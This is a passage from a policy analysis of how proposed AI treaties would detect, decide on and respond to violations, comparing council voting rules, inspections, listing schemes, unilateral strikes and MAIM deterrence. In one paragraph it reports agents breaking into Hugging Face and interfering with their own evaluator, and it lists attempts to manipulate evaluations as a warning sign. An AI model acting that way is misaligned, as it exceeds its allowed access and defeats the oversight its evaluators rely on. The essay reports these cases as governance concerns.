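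For incidents that are not severe enough on their own to need an international response, the team borrows from EU rules that require banks to combine related computer failures with the same cause. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the team's work, gives the example of sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok without the consent of the people shown, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image was severe enough for an international response, but the images as a group met the team's criteria.

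The later version adds a fourth pattern. Some harms are continuous, so a rule triggered by an event would either never apply or always apply. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances like those banks use for fraud, under which an unusual change in the rate of harm triggers action. This would suit chip accounting, where some computation always goes unverified. If a country normally can't account for 5% of its chip-hours, a jump to 9% should be questioned even if 9% is below the legal maximum. The treaty would still need the maximum, because a violator could raise the share a little every month until 9% looked normal.

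Under the criteria, five of the ten cases called for an international response, two called for an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Help with such weapons is on the list of immediate triggers, but the criteria first require that AI played a part, and nobody had confirmed that it did. The team's rule therefore has some of the weakness the team finds in other rules, because it requires proof before applying a trigger that was supposed to work without it. Another discarded case was an Israeli targeting system, which fell under the exemptions for military AI in existing laws. An agreement on AI development with the same exemption would not cover the projects that rival governments fear most.

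Gomez and colleagues studied only ten cases, which they chose and judged themselves, so their results can't show how often such rules would fail. They acknowledge that other assessors might classify some cases differently. Their most useful observation for a treaty is that early signs of most incidents are visible almost only to the developer, who has the least reason to report them. They therefore argue for compulsory reporting. The fine Spain received over Valencia's accounts suggests a way to enforce it. Governments that would hesitate to punish each other for a disputed training run may find it easier to agree on a penalty for a false report.

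## How would the proposed AI agreements decide on a violation?

MIRI has published two versions of its agreement, and they put different governments in charge of deciding on violations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a council of 15 states. The later version, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, starts with a council of only the United States and China. Both versions set almost identical limits on training and chips, so most of the difference in how they would handle a violation comes from the decision rules.

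### A council of fifteen or a council of two

| | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Most council decisions | Majority, with no vetoes | Consensus |
| Decisions of the technical staff | The council approves recommendations by majority | Either power can veto them |
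| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend this period | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Emergency change to a limit | Lasts 30 days, then needs a majority | Lasts 30 days, then needs consensus |
| Role of the other parties | A yearly conference elects ten council members and considers compliance | A review conference every three years |

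Under the November draft, a disagreement between the two powers stops a declared training run, which is the cautious outcome, but it also helps a violator by stopping the inspection of a suspected secret run. A government that expects its rival to refuse permission for an ordinary run therefore has an extra reason to carry it out in secret, since the government can block any inspection.

The 30-day limit on emergency changes has a similar effect. Suppose algorithms improve suddenly and the head of the technical staff halves the permitted size of a training run. In the book draft, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those voting. In the November draft, either power can restore the old limit by withholding its approval when the 30 days end. It may be able to act sooner, because each power also has a general veto over the technical staff, and it is unclear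 whether that veto applies to emergency changes during the first 30 days.

### Can a suspect stop its own inspection?

Under the November draft, an accused state that sits on the council can block a challenge inspection. Article X requires consensus for such an inspection, and Article III provides that a proposal fails without it. Neither article, nor Article XI on disputes, excludes the accused from the decision. MIRI's *Summary* confirms that the council acts by "unanimous consensus", yet it also suggests that the council could serve as "a neutral arbitrator". If the council has only two members and one accuses the other, neither member is neutral.

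Other countries don't have this protection. The United States and China could send inspectors to Brazil without its consent, but Brazil could not get an inspection of China unless China agreed. The council may invite other parties to its debates, but they cannot vote.

Enlarging the council would add vetoes. If each member is 90% likely to support an inspection of a third country, and the members decide independently, a council of two would approve 81% of requests and a council of five only 59%.

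Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, and the accused has no vote. The November draft only lets a party ask for an inspection, not demand one. This is odd, since its commentary calls challenge inspections "a critical function" and warns that parties may expect their rivals to cheat if there is no credible threat of detection.

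The book draft doesn't exclude the accused state from voting either, but that state has only one vote in 15. It has two better ways to obstruct an inspection, and the first is to deny the council a quorum. The council needs two thirds of its members, or ten, to make a decision, so the accused and five friendly states can prevent a vote by staying away, even if the other nine all want an inspection.

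The second, which exists in both drafts, is the choice of inspectors. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection have to approve the team. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if a state couldn't withdraw its approval later, but the drafts don't rule that out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state can reject names on the general list of inspectors, but it can't remove anyone from a team once it has been notified of an inspection.

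The book draft also leaves the size of the majority unclear, which could decide a close case. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which seems to mean eight of the 15 members. Article III requires simply "a majority", and for changes to technical limits it requires a majority of members "present and voting".

| Vote on an inspection | Majority of all 15 members | Majority of those present | Majority of votes cast |
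|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for, 7 against | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 7 for, 3 against, 2 abstaining, 3 absent | Rejected | Approved | Approved |
| 6 for, 4 against, 2 abstaining, 3 absent | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |

A government accused on the second or third vote would certainly argue that the first column applies. The articles also have smaller gaps of the same kind. Article III reserves two-thirds votes for hiring and dismissing the agency's head, yet Article IV requires two thirds of the council to exempt an activity such as medical AI from the training limits. The yearly conference considers compliance cases, but no article specifies the majority it needs or the measures it can take.

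It would be unfair to make too much of the wording, which lawyers could quickly fix. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a short introduction to the book draft, MIRI's team admits that it has no policy experts and "possibly made some foolish mistakes". The veto in the November draft is harder to fix because it was deliberate.

### Why the council shrank

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge because the two countries lead AI development, no agreement could work without them, and they would probably not leave their security to an international agency. Scher and colleagues expect each country to insist on verification based on its own analysis, and they want to meet that need while taking away as little autonomy as possible. They also doubt that an agency could build an intelligence service good enough to reassure anyone, something no agency has done before.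 They cite the INF Treaty, which left verification to the parties, as a precedent for their approach.

These are good reasons to let each power collect its own evidence, but weaker reasons to let it veto the other's inspections. The INF Treaty is a discouraging example, since its two parties never settled their accusations against each other.

Another reason is flexibility, since a council with fewer governments to consult can change the rules faster when they agree. But if the two governments disagree, a council of 15 that can outvote a minority is more flexible. Scher and colleagues also value consensus because it makes the agreement hard to weaken under short-term pressure. But consensus makes the agreement equally hard to strengthen, and an agreement that limits computation has to become stricter as algorithms improve.

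MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) offers a broader defence by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Such allies cooperate because they fear the same enemy, and don't need a court to keep them together. If Washington and Beijing both thought superintelligence was as dangerous as Hitler, a veto would do little harm, because neither would want to hide anything.

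The comparison with wartime alliances is weakest on detecting violations, where a decision rule matters most. An ally that stops fighting is easy to notice, but a government that secretly trains a model looks just like one that complies. MIRI imagines a case where one of the two powers is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. The hesitant power is more likely to cheat, and the November draft lets it block the inspection that would catch it. The "brief and uneasy" alliance of Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, one of MIRI's own examples, is also a warning, because Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941 while Japan still occupied much of the country.

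A defender of the November draft can still reply, with some truth, that China could keep inspectors out with or without a veto, since no vote will force a superpower to open a building. But a veto in the council is legal, while turning inspectors away at the site would break the agreement. Third countries asked to join sanctions would see a clear violation if inspectors were turned away, but only a disagreement after a veto.

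### What independent verification adds

The accuser can still gather evidence after a veto. Under Article X of the November draft, the United States and China each run their own verification, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. No party may interfere with this verification or conceal things from it. The technical staff must also give both countries everything they receive, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still compare the chips China had declared with factory records and power use.

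This makes it more likely that someone detects a violation. It does less to make other governments respond, because they have to take the accuser's word for evidence they can't see. That is a real weakness, given that the Yellow Rain accusations failed to convince America's friends. National intelligence also can't easily show what is inside a building, so the accuser itself may remain uncertain.

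Requiring the technical staff to share everything could deter whistleblowers and governments from giving them evidence. Scher and colleagues want whistleblowers to report violations safely, and Article X protects their identity. But another paragraph of the same article forbids the technical staff to "filter or withhold information" from the two powers. If a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese data centre to the technical staff, the Chinese government may therefore be entitled to read the report. It may also be entitled to read any American intelligence about China that the staff receive, so the United States would probably withhold its best evidence. An engineer would do better to approach a foreign government directly, which the draft also allows. The two paragraphs need an exception for evidence about the power that would receive it.

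### The case of an undeclared cluster

Suppose American intelligence finds credible signs of 2,000 H100 chips running in an undeclared building in China. (The procedure would be the same with the roles reversed.) At 40% of their rated speed, these chips need about 15 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest either draft permits. The United States complains on the day the run starts.

The drafts set the same deadlines but leave several steps without one. The table assumes that each council decision takes two days and the inspection takes three.

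| Step | Deadline | Completed on day |
|---|---|---|
| China acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1.5 |
| China provides an explanation | 5 days | 5 |
| The council approves an inspection | None | 7 |
| China grants access to the site | 24 hours after approval | 8 |
| Inspectors visit and report | None | 11 |
| The council decides whether there was a violation | None | 13 |

If everyone hurries, the ruling comes two days before the run ends. The five days for an explanation could also be read as starting only after the acknowledgement, in which case the ruling comes on day 14.5, hours before the run ends. The run would probably have started before anyone noticed the building. With 10,000 chips, the run would finish on day 3, before China's explanation was due.

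The United States could save five days by requesting an inspection immediately, since Article X doesn't require it to ask China for an explanation first. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and they think even five may be too long. But they set deadlines only for the accused country. Under either draft, the council could take three weeks to vote without breaking any rule, so setting deadlines for the council would help more than shortening China's.

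The evidence in this case is relatively simple, because both drafts forbid more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility and inspectors only have to count the chips. They would need records of what the chips did to prove an illegal training run. If they found those, they would not have to prove intent, because Article II presumes that unauthorised training beyond the limits is meant to create superintelligence. China could not then escape by claiming that the model was for weather forecasts. The drafts require "credible information" for an inspection, but they set no standard of proof for finding a violation and leave that decision to the council's judgment.

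Under the book draft, the other members can outvote China in both council decisions. The council could then order closer monitoring, order China to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The draft doesn't link these measures to particular violations, so the members would have to negotiate a penalty after a violation occurred.

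Each measure has a weakness. Monitoring and the surrender of hardware both need China's cooperation, and giving up the chips would not bring back a model that someone had already copied. A call for sanctions obliges nobody to impose them. The members could ask the UN Security Council to make sanctions binding, but China would have the veto there that the book draft denied it. The agency would reach a finding by majority vote, much as the IAEA does, and then leave enforcement to willing governments.

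Under the November draft, the formal procedure ends at the third row of the table if China objects. The objection blocks any inspection, and any finding or collective sanction also requires China's agreement.

Still, the veto that protects China also gives the United States some ways to retaliate within the agreement. American inspectors can refuse to approve any Chinese training run above 10^22 FLOP. The technical staff must authorise every transfer of AI chips, and the United States can veto their decisions, so it could stop deliveries of new chips to China until China admits inspectors. The United States could take these measures without a finding, a vote or proof, and could reverse them in a day.

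China could do the same in return, and legal AI development in both countries might stop. By the standards of people who want less AI development, this trade war would be fairly harmless, but the 2,000 chips in the undeclared building would keep running. Because these vetoes need no evidence, either country could also use them in a dispute unrelated to AI.

A modest change would close most of the gap. The November draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. It could let either power demand an inspection, which would go ahead unless both agreed to cancel it, and rely on the limit to prevent harassment. The INF Treaty set a partial precedent. In its first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year without the other's permission, but only at sites listed in the treaty. Allowing inspections of any building in the country is a much larger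 concession, and both armies would resist it. A finding of violation needs more safeguards than an inspection, because if either power could make the finding alone, the accuser would also be the judge. The two powers could appoint a panel of experts from other countries to make these findings, and do so before any dispute arises.

### Leaving instead of losing

A power that expects to lose a dispute can also withdraw. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the withdrawing power must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and the machines that make chips. In the November draft, the chips may go only to places the council approves, and a withdrawing council member could apparently still veto the choice.

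The year's notice protects the other parties only if the departing state keeps its promise to disarm. If it doesn't, it can use 1,000 chips to complete 12 runs of 10^24 FLOP before the withdrawal takes effect. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea's departure from the NPT and mention stronger options that they left out of their proposed agreement. These include switches that let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, and moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner left the agreement.

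Data centres in third countries are the more interesting option, because the host could cut the power without attacking anybody. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, so the idea would be somewhat familiar to them. But few governments would put military or intelligence work there, and the host would face heavy pressure from both sides.

Enforcement also affects what verification states would accept. Both drafts gather chips into a limited number of declared facilities. This makes the chips easier to count and, as Scher and colleagues point out, easier to disable if a party persists in a violation. They expect this threat to strengthen deterrence. But a government that hands over a complete register of its data centres gives its rival a list of targets. If it fears an attack, it has a reason to hide some chips even if it does not want to train anything illegal, and inspectors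 could mistake that caution for cheating.

### Agreeing on warning signs

The procedures described so far all start with an accusation. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests starting with a warning sign instead. She thinks the United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of its AI systems. She therefore proposes that they agree in advance on signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up, and on which development steps would slow down or pause when those signs appear.

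Wagman lists possible signs that could trigger a pause: AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing, and development methods that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing. A rule based on such signs would take effect before the harm occurs, unlike many incident rules. It would also make a pause less humiliating, because a laboratory can trigger one without breaking any promise.

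It would be hard to decide when a sign has appeared. Anyone with honest records can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but whether capabilities are outpacing safeguards is a matter of judgment, and the two governments would often have opposite interests in the answer. Wagman mentions the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. This seems to fit her second sign, but it is unclear how much worse than earlier attempts an incident would have to be to count. The agreement could include past incidents as examples, with a note on whether each would have triggered a pause. Negotiators would then have to argue about real cases, and they would discover their disagreements before the next incident.

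Wagman's signs, like the early signs of most AI incidents, are also mostly visible only inside a laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, and Wagman thinks they could supply part of the technical infrastructure. She accepts that they don't solve the problem between governments, since neither the American nor the Chinese government would know what was happening in the other country's laboratories.

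The penalty needed to deter a laboratory from hiding a warning sign depends on who has to pause. Suppose that a laboratory that reports a sign loses three months of progress while its foreign rivals continue, and that outsiders discover a concealed sign 25% of the time. The penalty for concealment then has to be worth more than 12 months of progress, or the laboratory gains by hiding the sign. If the rivals have to pause for the same three months, a laboratory that reports honestly loses hardly any of its position in the race, and a much smaller penalty is enough. But under a common pause, a country that is behind would have to stop because of events in a laboratory it can't inspect, and it might suspect the leader of inventing a warning sign to protect its lead. Wagman's outline doesn't settle who has to pause, which seems to me to matter more than the list of signs.

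Neither government is ready to operate such a rule yet. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 started a classified evaluation process for cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. If the two governments agreed on a warning sign now, it would be unclear whose announcement of it would count.

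MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would not seek such an agreement. They want the talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments, and to leave out export controls. This fits the first half of Wagman's plan, because experts could compare how they measure dangerous capabilities without promising to act on the results. It conflicts with the second half, in which she wants the consequences of cheating to be serious enough that compliance is the rational choice, because access to chips is one of the few things either side could withhold.

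### Pressure through a list

Wagman's answer to the lack of trust draws on her years of international work against money laundering, where she chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 founded FATF in 1989. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and governments work hard to stay off them.

Experts from other countries first check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether the laws work. Poor results lead to a closer review. In the round that began in 2014, for example, 20 or more bad ratings were enough to trigger one. The country normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the members can put it on the "grey list" and agree on a plan, with deadlines, for getting off the list. A separate "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

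Banks impose most of the punishment by examining payments to and from a listed country more closely, or by avoiding the country altogether. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the grey list reduces foreign capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. No government has to vote for this penalty or impose it on its own traders, which removes one of the usual reasons enforcers hold back.

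FATF decides by consensus, but a single objection doesn't normally block a listing. When the members discussed Pakistan in February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed listing it, according to press reports. China and Saudi Arabia then gave way, and Turkey could not stop the decision alone. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and changed many of its laws to get off it. The council in the November draft has only two members, so this looser form of consensus would make no difference there, but the draft could adopt it if the council grew.

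For AI, chip makers, cloud companies and insurers could play the part of the banks. A country that failed to keep a chip register or protect whistleblowers would go on a list, and companies would hesitate to supply its data centres. This might work quite well against middle-sized countries that want to import chips. It would probably work less well against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a listing would threaten China with a penalty it largely faces anyway, unless the agreement first relaxed those restrictions. Few companies would stop supplying the United States because a committee had listed it.

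FATF has had the same trouble with powerful members. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but over the next two years it did not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to.

The process is also slow. FATF's members meet three times a year, and more than a year may pass between a country's bad evaluation and its listing. A training run could end long before the first meeting. Lists are better suited to lasting failures, such as a government that never sets up an inspectorate or keeps filing incomplete registers. A treaty could use lists for those failures and a faster procedure for cases like the undeclared building with 2,000 chips. The faster procedure would include a pause and an inspection that the accused can't veto.

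## When do states act alone, and can decision rules prevent it?

Even when a veto stops a treaty body from acting, member states can still act on their own. A government that suspects a rival of breaking the agreement, and expects no help from the body, may sabotage the rival's project, seize its chips or bomb the building that houses it. Coercive measures are unilateral when one state, or a few, take them without a decision by the authorised body.

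A government has reason to act alone if it thinks the body will decide too late, that a member will block the decision, or that the body wants more proof than anyone can find in time. Each of these lowers the chance that waiting will stop the violation. Let *P* be the probability of a violation as the government sees it, and *H* the harm it expects if the violation succeeds. Let *a* be the chance that acting alone would stop the violation, and *b* the chance that the body would. Acting alone also has a price, *K*, such as retaliation or the loss of allies. The government acts alone when

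*PH*(*a* − *b*) > *K*.

If *P* is 60%, *H* is 100, *a* is 70% and *K* is 20, the government waits as long as it thinks the body has at least a 37% chance of success. A government that fears extinction might put *H* at 1,000. It would then wait only if the body's chance was at least 67%, close to the 70% chance of its own attack. If it thought the body had only a 10% chance, it would attack even if its suspicion (*P*) was only 4%. *K* is usually smaller than the total harm the attack does, because the victim of a mistake bears most of the damage.

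### Five governments and one false alarm

A single mistaken government can start an attack. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member that most overrates the step decides for the whole group. As a result, the step is taken more often than most members think wise, even if they all mean well.

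Suppose five states watch a harmless data centre, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a forbidden project and attacking. The chance that all five hold back is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one attacks. With 15 states, that chance rises to 54%. Requiring several states to agree before any attack nearly eliminates this error but lets more violators escape. The table assumes that each state recognises a real violation 80% of the time.

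| Who has to agree | Attack on a harmless site | Response to a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five | Practically 0% | 33% |

These figures change if all five states rely on the same intercepted message. They are then right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one attacks the harmless site falls from 23% to 5%. But a majority would also approve the attack 5% of the time, about 40 times as often as before. Relying on a single source therefore reduces the risk of a mistaken attack if any state can act alone, but increases it if the group decides by majority vote. States would do better to collect evidence separately and compare it before anyone acts.

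Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a member who wants to act should defer to the group, for example by treating the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance of a violation, and an alarm with the error rates above raises that to 64%. If another state has independently studied the same site and raised no alarm, the probability falls to 27%, and if two have, it falls to 7%. But this works only if the other states are silent because of their evidence and not for some other reason, such as protecting their trade.

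### A reactor that broke no rule

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and was completing near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited the site. The agency had found no violation, so its Board had nothing to decide. Israel feared that Iraq would finish the reactor legally and later use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israel also wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material.

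A faster or fairer vote on violations would therefore not have helped. Only tighter limits on what Iraq could own might have reassured Israel. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a government feared what a rival might do with a large but lawful stock of chips.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions, so *K* in the inequality turned out to be small.

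The attack may also have made Iraq's programme more dangerous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq's earlier work had lacked direction, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, reports that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Inspectors kept visiting the declared sites and did not find the secret ones until 1991.

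Israel's raid probably did not create Saddam's ambition to build a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki found recordings and documents in which he discussed the advantages of nuclear weapons against Israel from 1978 onwards, and Iraq was already at war with Iran when Israel attacked. The raid deprived him of one possible source of plutonium, but it also seems to have given the programme more money and urgency and led Iraq to pursue it out of the inspectors' sight.

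### Bombing first, inspecting later

In August 1998, after bombings of its embassies in Africa, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it said was involved in making chemical weapons. Roberts writes that the Clinton administration apparently failed to persuade critics of its claim. He adds that the United States took only an occasional interest in international arms control bodies and, when it did, preferred to enforce the rules alone.

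That December, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed UN inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq didn't let any back in until November 2002. For almost four years, foreign governments had to guess what Iraq was doing from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and defectors. One defector, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. German intelligence passed it to the Americans, who relied on it heavily. Several governments that later opposed the invasion also believed Iraq still had forbidden weapons, so the agreement among governments about the weapons was partly the result of shared errors.

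Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and threatened serious consequences. All 15 members voted for it, but it did not specify who would decide whether Iraq had failed. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections that winter and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed an ultimatum, but France threatened a veto and few members were certain to vote in favor. The three sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

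The Council's decision rule probably explains little about the invasion of Iraq, although the American and British governments blamed the Council's deadlock. President George W. Bush had sent a large army to the Gulf and wanted to remove Saddam. A majority vote without vetoes would probably also have gone against Bush, and he would probably have invaded anyway. The veto threat did make the war look less legitimate. A strict deadline might have done harm by forcing the Council to rule in March on false evidence, before the inspectors had finished.

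### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June by striking three sites, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, according to an IAEA report of November 2026 whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

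The finding gave Israel a useful argument and may have affected the exact timing of the attack, but it can hardly have caused the war, because Israel had prepared the operation for months. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had given the order in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April 2025. Donald Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st day.

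Diplomatic options also remained when Israel began bombing Iran. American and Iranian negotiators planned to meet on 15 June, and Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback to restore UN sanctions, as they did that September. No state could block snapback, but that did not persuade Israel to wait, because it wanted to destroy the enrichment plants and sanctions can't do that.

The strikes had some success. In November 2025, Iran's foreign minister said the country was not enriching uranium because the attacks had hit its plants, Radio Farda reported. But inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Since then, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify how much is left or where it is. Iran had also told the IAEA about a new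 enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The bombing prevented the visit, and inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium "without delay". Iran said the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran. An April ceasefire and a June memorandum did not settle the conflict, and the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The Board reported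 Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, after both wars had begun.

Since February, inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation", but said in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This does not prove that Iran has a bomb programme, and Iran denies having one. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* describes the resulting deadlock. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no state can suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats stop and Iran has guarantees against new ones.

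The unilateral strikes made the official decision procedure harder to use because it depends on evidence that inspectors can no longer collect. An AI agreement should state whether a party must admit inspectors after an attack. It could require access within a fixed time and forbid further strikes on a site while inspectors are there.

In early December 2026 the Strait of Hormuz was still largely closed and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Trump presented the war as necessary to prevent an Iranian bomb, telling a defence forum that "we were forced to do it", according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War*.

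### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. The strictest view is that an attack must already have begun. A broader one goes back to 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments accept this as a right to stop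 an imminent attack, and a UN panel endorsed it in 2004. The panel added that a state facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. The broadest view, which the United States adopted in 2002 and few other governments have accepted, allows force against a grave danger even if nobody knows when or where the attack will come.

A forbidden training run is hard to fit into any of these readings. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and the state responsible may not intend one. If the danger is that the system escapes control, its builder would be among the victims. Supporters of early action can argue that a threat should count as imminent at the last chance to prevent disaster, which may come before anyone can see it approaching. The argument has some force for AI, since nobody can recall a model once it has been copied. But Israel could have made the same argument for attacking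 Osirak, and the Security Council called that attack a clear violation of the Charter.

A state has more freedom to act alone if it doesn't use force. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state injured by a treaty violation can take countermeasures, such as breaking a trade promise to the violator. If it was wrong about the violation, it has broken the law itself. Some cyber sabotage might qualify as a countermeasure, but an operation that wrecked a data centre could well count as force.

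The same rules require a state to stop its countermeasures once the violation has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. Neither MIRI draft creates such a court, but if an AI treaty did, an accused state could legally protect itself from countermeasures by pausing the disputed training run and submitting to the court.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think AI powers will restrain one another without a treaty body. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

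*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it controls the system, and they may all suffer if it loses control. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project. They could secretly degrade training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, nobody gains by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat slows both sides, whereas in a race each side speeds up to stay ahead.

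Nuclear retaliation normally follows an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to strike while the danger is still open to interpretation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such deterrence requires clearly announced red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to sabotage a project. A laboratory's security must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals but not so strong that foreign governments can neither see its progress nor disrupt it. Governments may also be too slow to develop the means of sabotage.

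This balance may not last. If laboratories learn to resist spies and cyberattacks, missiles will be the only remaining threat, and *Against racing to AGI* calls the result "a dangerously unstable situation". An agreement that encourages better security, for instance to protect model weights from theft, could push states towards that situation.

MAIM is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse, since each power decides for itself whether to sabotage a project. If three powers each had an independent 5% chance a year of sabotaging a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 14% in the first year and 79% over ten years. A mistake may do little damage if it only interrupts a training run, but it could do much more if the victim decides that a war has begun.

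MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points to another assumption, that rivals can observe some stage of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent more capable systems. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the nuclear analogy holds. Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis (one of the November draft's writers) also question whether powerful states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival.

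Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight. They argue that even allies would then have reason to fear a loss of control. This is a plausible reason to act, but it leaves open when a government should do so. A laboratory can hand over its research to AI systems gradually, and its rivals, who would have to infer from outside when the recursion began, could easily disagree by months.

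A treaty could supply some things MAIM lacks, including written limits, inspectors and someone to consult before attacking. The threat of sabotage would give the treaty a response that no veto can block. Both MIRI drafts try to combine the two.

### A treaty clause that permits attacks

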